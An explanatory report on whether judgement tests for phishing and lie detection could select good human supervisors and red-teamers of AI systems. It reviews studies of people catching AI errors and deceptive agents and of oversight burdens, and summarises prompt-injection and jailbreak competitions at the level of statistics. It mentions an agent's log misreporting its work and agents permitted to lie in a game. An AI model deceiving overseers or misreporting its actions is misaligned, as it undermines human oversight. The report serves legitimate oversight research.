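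Before these adjustments, clicking on one email was associated with an 11.6 percentage point higher chance of clicking on the next. With both adjustments, the figure was 7.1 points. A model that used a different method and adjusted only for lasting differences gave 1.4 points. Hydari and colleagues conclude that the real effect of clicking probably lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

They also say that lasting differences may account for 85–90% of the apparent effect, but that holds only at the lower limit. At the upper limit, the share would be about 40%. The study therefore supports the view that some people are persistently susceptible, but it does not show how much of repeated clicking this explains.

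Even at the lower limit, people who clicked and saw the page became slightly more likely to click again. This doesn't show that the page did harm, because they might have clicked even more often without it. The San Diego trial made that comparison and found a small benefit.

Some pages may work better than others. People who had clicked and then saw a page with none of the features that the researchers coded were about six percentage points more likely to click on the next email. The increase almost disappeared after pages that explained how the email had played on emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report phishing. But the university didn't assign the pages at random, and it used the explanations about emotions only after emails that appealed to curiosity, so the kind of email could explain part of the difference.

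Hydari and colleagues suggest that people who click repeatedly may need lasting technical protection or changes to their work more than another friendly training page.

### The evidence for training

In early laboratory studies of embedded training, people played an office worker and received instruction as soon as they clicked on a phishing email. They became better at identifying phishing and retained the lessons for at least several days. Click rates then fell over time at some workplaces that adopted the method.

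*Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (2019) reports this pattern across six institutions, which sent more than 2.9 million simulated emails. The median click rate was 16.7%, and employees were less likely to click after repeated campaigns. But a falling click rate is weak evidence of learning without an untrained group for comparison. In San Diego, replacing the vacation message with the Outlook one would have cut clicks by more than 90% even if no one had learned anything.

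Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe one by Caputo's group that found no significant benefit from training over three rounds of simulated phishing. In a trial by Lain's group, which sent employees eight emails over 15 months, those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't.

Research on lie detection supports training somewhat better than selection. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies with control groups in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that trained people were more accurate by about 0.33 standard deviations. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, as Bond and DePaulo's figures suggest, training would raise average accuracy from 54% to about 57%.

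Training improved people's ability to catch lies by 0.42 standard deviations and to recognise truths by 0.06. They probably learned to tell the two apart slightly better, because if they had only become more suspicious, they would have got worse at recognising truths. Teaching people what to listen for in a story worked better than teaching them about body language or telling them whether their verdicts were right.

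In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a sham course, no training, or training in reading very brief facial expressions, the skill that Frank and Ekman linked to catching serious lies. The trained group was no better at detecting lies. With about 30 people in each group and only five videos per person, the study could easily have missed a gain of several percentage points, but its result makes a large improvement unlikely.

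### Why do test scores improve more than behaviour?

People in laboratory studies pay more attention to the training than employees do. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which participants spent 15 minutes on it, while most San Diego employees spent seconds. The financial technology firm made the training compulsory and still found no clear benefit.

Researchers often test people straight after a course, but what people learn can fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their level before training within four or five months, and one in which the improvement disappeared after a month.

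Some of the improvement may not come from the training. In a talk that SC Media covered, Christian Dameff, one of the San Diego researchers, described the usual laboratory study as "Pull in some grad students, test 'em, train 'em, test 'em again." People often do better on a second test just because they have already taken the first, so a study also needs a group that takes both tests without the training.

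Even real learning has less effect at work than in a test, because people at work don't check every email. Suppose a course raises the share of phishing that people recognise when they check from 60% to 75%, but they still check only 30% of their mail. In a test, they catch 15 percentage points more phishing. At work, the share they catch rises from 18% to 22.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. A course that taught them nothing about recognising phishing but persuaded them to check 40% of their mail would raise the share caught at work to 24%, while leaving their test scores unchanged.

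This limits how far a test can show whether training worked, but tests are much better for comparing groups than for ranking individuals because luck in individual scores largely averages out over a group. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as it did among Canfield's participants, a trial with 100 trained and 100 untrained people would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 4.4 points. If each person were instead sent one simulated email, detecting a benefit as small as San Diego's would take about 6,000 people in each group.

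Most employers can therefore measure what a course teaches but not whether it reduces clicks. A test is still a useful first check, because a course that doesn't improve recognition has to work some other way, such as by making people more cautious. The employer should score discrimination and response bias separately to distinguish better recognition from greater caution. It should also test people a few months after the course, using emails that the course didn't include.

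### Would feedback teach people when to doubt themselves?

Canfield and colleagues argue that people learn little from ordinary work about their mistakes with phishing. When they correctly trust a legitimate email, a reply or a completed order soon confirms it, but if they fall for a phishing email, they may not find out for months, and may not know which message was responsible. They may never find out if the attacker used their account only to reach someone else. This could explain why participants who were 90–99% confident about a phishing email were right only 56% of the time.

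Embedded training fills only part of this gap, because people who don't click get no feedback. Canfield and colleagues suggest testing full feedback, which would also tell people when they had rightly refused a phishing email. That would be hard to do at work, because someone who didn't click may have recognised the attack, found the message boring or never opened it. Reporting an email is a clearer sign of having recognised the attack, but only about one in ten employees at the financial technology firm did that.

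A judgement test avoids this problem because people give a verdict on every email. It can also include feedback on legitimate emails they wrongly flag, which simulated phishing never does. It gives them far more practice too. The San Diego training groups averaged about one visit to a training page per person over eight months, whereas a ten-minute test with answers would give each person feedback on 40 emails.

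Some evidence from baggage screening suggests that practice like this works. Canfield and colleagues cite experiments in which screeners had short bursts of practice with frequent threats and feedback. The screeners then detected more threats, even after returning to work where threats were rare and they got no feedback. However, such practice also makes people more inclined to judge an item a threat, so detecting more threats doesn't prove that they have become better at telling threats from harmless items.

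The weak effect of feedback in Hauch's review is a reason for caution. Canfield and colleagues conclude from research on lie detection that training should tell people whether they are using the right clues, as well as whether their verdict was correct. This should be easier with emails than with lies, because a trainer can show why a web address is false but often can't point to anything in a liar's behaviour that would help people spot other liars.

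To improve their resolution, people would have to learn which of their judgements rest on good evidence. For instance, they might learn to trust a judgement based on a web address more than one based on a familiar logo. Better accuracy would not necessarily improve resolution, and neither would telling people they are overconfident, if they responded by lowering every confidence rating equally.

Canfield and colleagues cite evidence on how practice with feedback affects people's ability to detect threats, but they say more research is needed on whether it would also improve confidence judgements. A trial would have to avoid mistaking a chance rise in scores for a real improvement. Feedback might encourage people to use more of the confidence scale, and if they moved from two confidence bands to six, chance alone would raise the average resolution score on a 38-email test by about 0.02. That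 is twice the size of a real gain of half a standard deviation, which a trial with about 63 people in each group would otherwise have a good chance of detecting.

Researchers could reduce this problem by using the corrected resolution score, or by giving everyone the same few confidence levels. They would also need to retest people weeks later on unfamiliar kinds of phishing, to find out whether any gain lasts and carries over. The most useful measure would be whether people seek a second opinion on the emails they would otherwise misjudge.

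### Using scores to direct help

A mistaken test result does less harm when an employer uses it to decide whom to help than whom to hire. An employee might spend perhaps half an hour on help they didn't need, whereas an applicant could be turned down for a job. Testing may still embarrass low scorers and make high scorers complacent. The San Diego hospital system assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, and an employer using a test to direct help could make the same promise.

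Choosing whom to help is worthwhile only if the help works and is too expensive to give to everyone. Suppose that 100 of an employer's 1,000 employees would fall for phishing in a year, and that test scores correlate at 0.21 with resistance, as in Florida. About 16% of the 200 lowest scorers would fall for it, accounting for 32 of the 100 failures. The table shows how many failures the employer would prevent.

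| Who gets the help | If it prevents one failure in ten | If it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people chosen at random | 2 | 10 |
| The 200 lowest scorers | 3 | 16 |
| All 1,000 people | 10 | 50 |

If the help is something cheap with little effect, such as a web page, the employer may as well give it to everyone. A test makes more sense for deciding who gets something scarce, such as an hour with a trainer. For staff who have already received several simulated phishing emails, the employer could use their click records instead, although these also fail to identify some susceptible people. In San Diego, hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. New staff have no such record, so a test could be most useful for them.

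The employer would also be assuming that the people most at risk can benefit from the help. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon's group in which employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take intensive training. In the next five simulations, they still failed more often than their colleagues, though they may have improved, since they started from a much higher failure rate.

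An employer could find out by offering the help to a random half of the low scorers and a random half of the high scorers, and comparing clicks in all four groups. If the help reduced clicks as much among high scorers as among low scorers, choosing people by their scores would gain nothing, even if the test had correctly identified who was most at risk.

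## Would such a test pick good supervisors of AI systems?

No study appears to have given people an email test and then recorded how well they supervised an AI system. An employer can still ask how similar the two tasks are, and who is good at finding mistakes or deception in a system's work.

### What supervisors do

Supervisors may rate a model's answers, investigate alerts or approve the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. Rating short answers is the most like judging emails, because the rater reads one item and gives a verdict. Investigating alerts is like sorting reported emails, since another person or program has already flagged each item as suspicious. Approving actions is less similar, because the supervisor has to predict what running a command or opening a file will do, often while busy with something else.

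An email test resembles only one part of a supervisor's job, which is checking finished work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and watching it work, as well as checking the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking results won't reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to judge what an agent is doing while it runs.

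Even that check can involve far more reading than an email. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent that records each step in text and screenshots. Most found the records too long or repetitive. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

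The agent also writes much of the evidence about its own work. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the agent had added only two. A supervisor who doubts the agent's account may have little other evidence to check, whereas someone who doubts an email can phone the sender.

Judging emails mostly takes everyday knowledge, whereas a supervisor may have to judge code or medical advice. Supervisors may also have help from other AI tools, and using that help well is a separate skill. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with advice from a model. Their score was the chance that they would find a random lie more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing would score 0.5. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but the people it advised scored 0.76. With a tool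 that accurate, the best reviewer may be the one who knows when to accept its judgement, and an email test without tools doesn't measure that.

### Sending the right cases to a specialist

An email test could still be useful if it measured a skill that supervisors need for every kind of review. Resolution is the most promising candidate, because supervisors who know when they are unsure can pass the right cases to someone else.

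Suppose two reviewers, Erin and Farid, each judge 100 answers and would get 80 right on their own. Each may send 20 cases to a specialist who is always right, and both choose the cases they feel least sure about. Erin is wrong on ten of the 20 she sends. Farid's confidence is unrelated to his accuracy, so he is wrong on only about four of his.

| | Erin | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without help | 20 | 20 |
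| Mistakes the specialist corrects | 10 | 4 |
| Mistakes left | 10 | 16 |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 84% |

Farid would have to be right 87.5% of the time on his own to match Erin's result. If the specialist were right only 90% of the time, both reviewers would each end up with two more mistakes, and Erin would still have six fewer than Farid. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, similarly reports that an AI adviser that is less accurate but has better resolution can make joint decisions more accurate.

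Erin's resolution is unusually high. By the Brier formula, it is 0.0225 before any increase from luck, whereas the true average for Canfield's participants was probably 0.01 or less. If her resolution were 0.01, Erin would pass on eight of her mistakes instead of ten, which is still twice as many as Farid.

A short test could distinguish Erin from Farid, but it would be less reliable for people who are more alike. If they each judged 40 emails, Erin would make more mistakes in her eight least certain verdicts than Farid would in his about 85% of the time. If two people were wrong, on average, in 40% and 30% of their least certain verdicts, the test would rank them correctly about 57% of the time and in the wrong order about 25% of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time.

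Very short tests may produce no score for some people. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used a six-question test and could not score the resolution of anyone who got every question right or every question wrong. In one group, that was 64 of 146 people.

People's resolution, or how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, may also change when they work with AI. In the first of two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), resolution was lower among people who asked an AI system for advice. In the second, simply showing people the advice had no such effect. If asking for advice lowers resolution, a test taken without AI could overstate how well a supervisor will know when to escalate.

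### How often do people catch the system's mistakes?

In experiments by Khan's group (2024), a model argued for one of two answers, possibly the wrong one, and judges then chose between them. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes that work and reports a study closer to ordinary use, in which the model was usually right and participants knew it.

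The study's 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned a model (GPT-3.5) and answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right three times out of four. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its direct answers.

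The published totals imply that participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong (38%), and rejected about 18% of its right answers. That is a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for Canfield's participants on emails. Even 0.6 overstates how well participants detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

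Deliberate deception can be even harder to spot. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) set up a game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a stolen password, knowing that one of them was allowed to lie. They picked the right agent in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. For a choice between two options, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct), which here is about 0.2, roughly the same as in research on human liars.

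The lying agent asked questions back three times as often as the honest one, hedged more and gave slightly shorter answers. A simple statistical model that used these habits picked the right agent 75.6% of the time. However, that model had learned from hundreds of games, while a player saw only one conversation with each agent. Another AI system might not have the same habits, or its developers might have trained them away.

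*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used a task more like a supervisor's job. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%.

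### Who catches them?

Knowledge of the subject predicted success in the programming study. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The correlation between self-rated skill and success was 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.60. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

Individuals' success was inconsistent. The published totals imply that six people fixed both of their silent errors, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither, while one other person had a usable result for only one error. The correlation between fixing one error and fixing the other is therefore about 0.11, close to the 0.12 between clicks on two phishing emails in Hydari's university records. With so few people, the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.4, and differences in difficulty between the tasks probably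 lowered the estimate. If the correlation is 0.11, a test would need about thirty silent errors to reach a reliability of 0.8 and would take roughly four hours at these participants' pace.

Recchia and colleagues gave participants four reasoning tests after the main task. Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at judging logical arguments. It did not correlate significantly with a test of puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, although Jones and colleagues found that people who did better on similar puzzles were also better at judging emails. None of the tests that Recchia and colleagues included in their fuller statistical models predicted the main results.

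These low correlations may understate the real links, because a score from four questions depends heavily on luck. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the score's reliability would be only about 0.17, and correcting for this would raise the correlation with numeracy from 0.25 to about 0.6. A study with forty questions per person would be a much better test of which abilities matter.

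Suppose that judging emails and supervising AI systems have only verbal reasoning in common. Verbal reasoning correlates with email scores at about 0.44 in Kleitman's data. If it correlates with supervising performance at 0.25, email scores will correlate with supervising performance at about 0.11. An employer who chose the top fifth of applicants by email score would then gain only about 0.15 standard deviations in performance. The gain could be larger if both tasks also depend on a habit of checking, but a Python test looks more useful for choosing someone to supervise a coding agent.

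Research on persuasion also suggests that knowledge helps more than general traits do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political issues with either an AI system or a human persuader. Only two of the 14 participant characteristics tested clearly affected the AI system's lead over the human persuaders. The lead was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was also larger among people who had initially disagreed more with the position being argued.

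That analysis can't show who is easiest to persuade, because a trait that made people more open to both kinds of persuader would leave the lead unchanged. It also measured persuasion rather than deception, although some of the persuaders' claims were false. Whether people felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so a supervisor's sense that something is wrong may be a poor guide.

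In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Their accuracy was close to chance, and more confident participants were not more accurate. Age was the only demographic characteristic linked to accuracy, with younger people doing better.

### Would confidence or carefulness reveal the good supervisors?

Confidence was also a poor guide to errors in the programming study. Participants rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent error. If they had sent a specialist everything they rated 3 or lower, the specialist would have seen only nine of those 43 errors. Erin's advantage depends on feeling unsure about mistakes, and these participants were confident in most of the solutions where they had missed one.

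Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they had caught the silent error and 3.49 when they had missed it. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more checks than others. An employer could therefore use the ratings to choose which cases to recheck, but not to decide whom to hire.

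People who are careful in one part of the job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

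Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and grow more relaxed, but most of the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Logs of what people approved would be better evidence than these self-reports. Still, the results fit the earlier example of Carla and Dev, in which recognising a threat and remembering to check for one were separate abilities.

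### How developers screen the people who rate answers

AI developers already use short tests to choose people who rate models' answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on one of its language models, describes four tests for applicants. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing. In the second and third, applicants had to rank or grade answers much as Meta's own staff would. In the last, they wrote answers.

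Research teams often use shorter tests. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), researchers gave candidates ten examples to judge and kept those who scored above 80%, which means at least nine right if each example counted equally. Meta's third test had 31 questions and required agreement on at least 27. The table gives a simple calculation of how often people would pass each test, depending on their long-run rate of agreement with the right answers.

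| Long-run agreement | Pass with 9 of 10 | Pass with 27 of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 38% | 23% |
| 90% | 74% | 81% |

The ten-question test would reject about a quarter of the people with 90% agreement and accept more than a third of those with 80%. Both tests also measure agreement with the developer's standards. That makes sense when the job is to apply those standards, but someone could judge every ordinary answer as the developer would and still miss a deceptive one.

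No study appears to report how well raters' scores on such a test predict the accuracy of their later work. The closest study is *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), which compared several ways of screening people who rate AI-generated images. A three-question test left too few raters and slowed the work, so the researchers chose a different filter, partly because raters who passed it agreed with one another fairly well. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because raters who make the same mistakes also agree.

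Other results suggest that employers can't rely on a single screen. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that some workers with Amazon's top qualification for online tasks consistently produced poor work. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters of writing feedback had to pass a quiz, but the researchers also checked their work after every batch. They removed the work of raters who failed and had other people redo about 360 responses.

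*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined whether background and personality could identify inconsistent raters. The links were too weak for screening, and the paper concludes that inconsistency isn't a stable trait. That conclusion goes too far, since people can differ consistently in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture. A sample of a rater's work might still predict how consistent they will be.

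Companies that train models could answer much of this question by comparing each rater's entry score with later checks of their work, and they probably already have the records. They would have to correct for range restriction, because the people they rejected have no later work to check.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as examples. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

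These duties don't apply yet. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Portuguese law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of other products or keep them safe.

The Act does not specify a test of competence, so employers will have to decide how to demonstrate it. A good score on an email test would be weak evidence that someone understands the limits of a credit-scoring system. An exercise using that system's past mistakes would be much more relevant. Competence is only one of the requirements, and an organisation that chose excellent overseers but gave them no power to reject a decision would still not meet the Act's requirements.

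### Would better working conditions matter more?

Some researchers and employers may reasonably think that workload, tools and time matter more than who supervises. In the programming study, participants fixed 8% of silent errors on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. That gap is wider than the one between beginners, who fixed 17%, and advanced programmers, who fixed 57%.

Practice and feedback may also help a lot. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only 18 people contributed to that comparison, so the true gap may be smaller, but it suggests that a warning can make people more attentive and that this effect can fade quickly.

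Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find errors, but participants who found an error also had to fix it. Researchers would have to assign different time limits at random to separate these explanations.

Workload plausibly makes supervision harder in ordinary jobs. In Wu's survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Even a skilled supervisor who can't read everything has to choose what to check.

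Better tools don't always improve supervision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it but were not clearly more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Recchia's group had more success by showing people the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall improvement was too small to be significant.

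None of these experiments varied supervisors' authority, and none compared choosing better people with improving their conditions. An employer could make that comparison by planting known mistakes in the work its supervisors review, as airports already do, and varying the size of their queues at random. The results would show which supervisors miss the most mistakes, and whether a shorter queue helps everyone or mainly those who were already good at the job.

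## Would such a test pick good red-teamers?

In an email test, people judge finished items. Red-teamers instead have to invent ways a system might fail, try them, and change their approach when those attempts don't work. Someone can be very good at spotting a false web address and have no idea how to make a chatbot break its rules. The case for the test is therefore weaker for red-teamers than for supervisors, whose work at least includes judging finished items.

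The test would be more relevant if people who detect deception well were also good at deceiving.

### Are good lie detectors also good liars?

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can’t kid a kidder*, examined this with a game. Fifty-one people in small groups took turns speaking for about 20 seconds on subjects such as a smoking ban. A card told the speaker whether to give a true or a false opinion, and the rest of the group judged which it was. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

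The researchers gave each person two d′ scores, one as a judge and one as a speaker. A speaker's d′ is low when others can't tell that speaker's lies from truths. The two scores correlated at −0.35, so better judges tended to be better liars. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of −0.47 from a repeat of the game with 75 people.

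That correlation is strong for such noisy scores. In the second experiment, each person judged 64 statements. Luck alone would give their d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.31, and the actual figure was 0.50. By a rough calculation, both scores had a reliability of about 0.6, which would put the true correlation near −0.8. Lying and detecting lies would then be almost the same skill, even though the judges as a group did no better than chance.

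There are reasons to doubt a link that strong. Members of each group judged one another, so their scores weren't independent, although the usual significance tests assume they are. People who badly wanted the £50 may also have tried harder at both roles. Two earlier studies, in which liars and judges did not interact, found no link, and the results of another experiment in which people took both roles didn't fit a general ability either.

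Even if the link is real, it concerns talking to strangers face to face. Suppose email scores correlate with detecting lies, detecting lies with telling them, and telling lies with red-teaming, each at 0.4. If nothing else connects the test with the job, email scores will correlate with red-teaming at 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06.

### A few people make most of the attempts

Red-teamers' results vary widely. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early programme at the AI company Anthropic that paid 324 crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to make language models say harmful things. About 50 of them made some 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Workers were paid per task, and a few padded their totals by reusing one template with different words. But the researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, and some were clearly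 better than others.

A recent public competition was even more unequal. In it, 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had about 88% of the successes. The table shows what this implies if both groups were the same 50 people.

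| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,780 | about 79 |
| Successes per person | about 152 | about 2.5 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

On these figures, the leaders succeeded no more often per attempt than anyone else, but they made sixty times as many attempts, or about 340 a day for two weeks. There could still be a difference in skill, because participants chose their own targets, and success rates ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least. Early success probably encouraged people to continue. But persistence clearly mattered a great deal, and a ten-minute email test doesn't measure it.

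### Do the same people succeed again?

The best evidence comes from within a single contest. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an AI security competition with a series of challenges and a harder final one. Of the 124 teams that had solved at least ten challenges, 73 (59%) solved the final. Of the 93 active teams that had solved fewer, 46 tried the final, and only one of those 46 (2%) solved it.

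Among the teams that tried the final, having ten solves correlated at about 0.5 with solving it. That is far higher than any correlation between an email test and behaviour. But the teams were working on similar problems within the same contest, so some of the correlation reflects how much time each team had to spare.

Nobody appears to have published how well a person's results in one red-teaming competition predict their results in the next. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted Dziemian's competition and an earlier one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts. The company could probably measure this by comparing the results of anyone who entered both under the same account.

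There is little evidence on what else predicts success. Being a native speaker helps in some cases. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers got harmful responses 76% of the time, compared with 60% for automatically translated prompts. But results varied between speakers of the same language, and some did no better than the automatic system. The study had at most three speakers per language, too few to show why some did better than others.

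Profession and subject knowledge are harder to assess. Ganguli and colleagues collected their data anonymously, so they could not link people's backgrounds to their results and did not know which workers had expert knowledge.

### How organisations recruit red-teamers

Several large red-teaming programmes have admitted many people and paid them for results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, to which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers. Participants could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions they got a guarded model to answer. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

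Gray Swan's competitions were open to the public. The 2025 competition had a prize fund of $171,800 and separate leaderboards for the number of successes, speed and being first to succeed. Separate leaderboards reward different kinds of red-teamer, whereas a single ranking would mostly reward whoever had the most time.

Other organisers look for particular knowledge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises by who took part, listing nine with experts in a subject such as medicine or law, four with expert red-teamers and two with crowdworkers. One exercise appears in two of these groups.

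None of these programmes appears to have chosen people by a judgement test. An organisation that pays only for successes has little reason to use one, because an unsuccessful participant costs it almost nothing. Choosing well matters more when the organisation pays a salary or gives red-teamers access to confidential systems.

### Why the best individuals may not make the best team

An organisation usually wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible, but two excellent red-teamers may find the same ones. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and an employer can hire two of three candidates.

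| | Weaknesses found | Total | New ones added to Gita's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | – |
| Hugo | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Irene | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 3 |

Hiring the two top scorers, Gita and Hugo, would uncover seven weaknesses. Gita and Irene would uncover nine, although Irene has the lowest score.

Real successes overlap too. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks from one participant that differed by only a few words. The attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the weakness they exploited was important, but a leaderboard would count it many times.

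A large group of red-teamers can also miss kinds of attack. Anthropic's staff found some that none of the 324 crowdworkers had tried. No crowdworker tested the models' ability to write harmful code, perhaps because few were programmers.

There is also a case for hiring the strongest people, because one person who can beat the hardest system may be worth several who can't. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks they tried that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

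No study appears to have compared a team of top scorers with a more varied team of the same size. An organisation could make the comparison with its existing records by counting the distinct weaknesses that different combinations of its red-teamers would have found.

### A paid trial on a system with known weaknesses

An employer could instead pay candidates to spend a few hours attacking an older system whose weaknesses it already knows. This would test candidates on the work itself and show how many weaknesses each one finds, and which ones.

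At an invented rate of $50 an hour, a four-hour trial would cost $200 per candidate, compared with $5 for an email test. If the trial predicted performance as well as work samples do in other jobs, a correlation of about 0.33, hiring the top fifth of candidates would raise average performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Hiring the top fifth on the email test, with a correlation of 0.06, would raise it by 0.08 standard deviations. No one seems to have measured either correlation for red-teamers, but a trial would not need to be very accurate to justify an extra $195 per candidate for a salaried job.

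The system that candidates attack has to be the right difficulty, because one that nobody can break won't separate good candidates from bad. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams attacked models behind various defences, and the levels it lists had between 0 and 23 solves.

Suppose two candidates each make 50 independent attempts, and one is twice as likely to succeed on each attempt. If their success rates are 6.4% and 3.2%, the better candidate will get more successes only about 69% of the time. On an easier system, with rates of 40% and 20%, that rises to about 98%.

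*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later Anthropic project, offers a way to score partial success. Red-teamers had eight target questions, and an automatic grader compared the answers they obtained with those of an unguarded model. An employer could use the same method with harmless secrets in place of dangerous questions. The employer should also give credit for weaknesses it didn't know about, or it would penalise the most inventive candidates.

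A trial has its own limitations. Candidates may have already read about the known weaknesses, and four hours shows little about who will still be trying new ideas after two weeks. For experienced applicants, a record of past finds would help show whether they persist.

### Knowing whether a failure is real

Good resolution could help red-teamers with one part of their job, deciding which apparent failures to report. Someone then has to check those reports.

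In Dziemian's competition, participants saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 (13%) counted as successes. Many participants probably submitted attacks they doubted would count, so the success rate is weak evidence of what they believed. An employer who had to check every report by hand would still want a higher rate.

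Checking reports can be expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines 112 reports that an AI system produced about the Firefox browser, 22 of which counted as security vulnerabilities. It estimates that checking costs $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability, assuming an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report. Human red-teamers may do better or worse than that system.

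Often, though, a red-teamer doesn't need good resolution, because they can run the attack again, which is a better guide than their own confidence. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. But if an attack works half the time, five more attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one further success.

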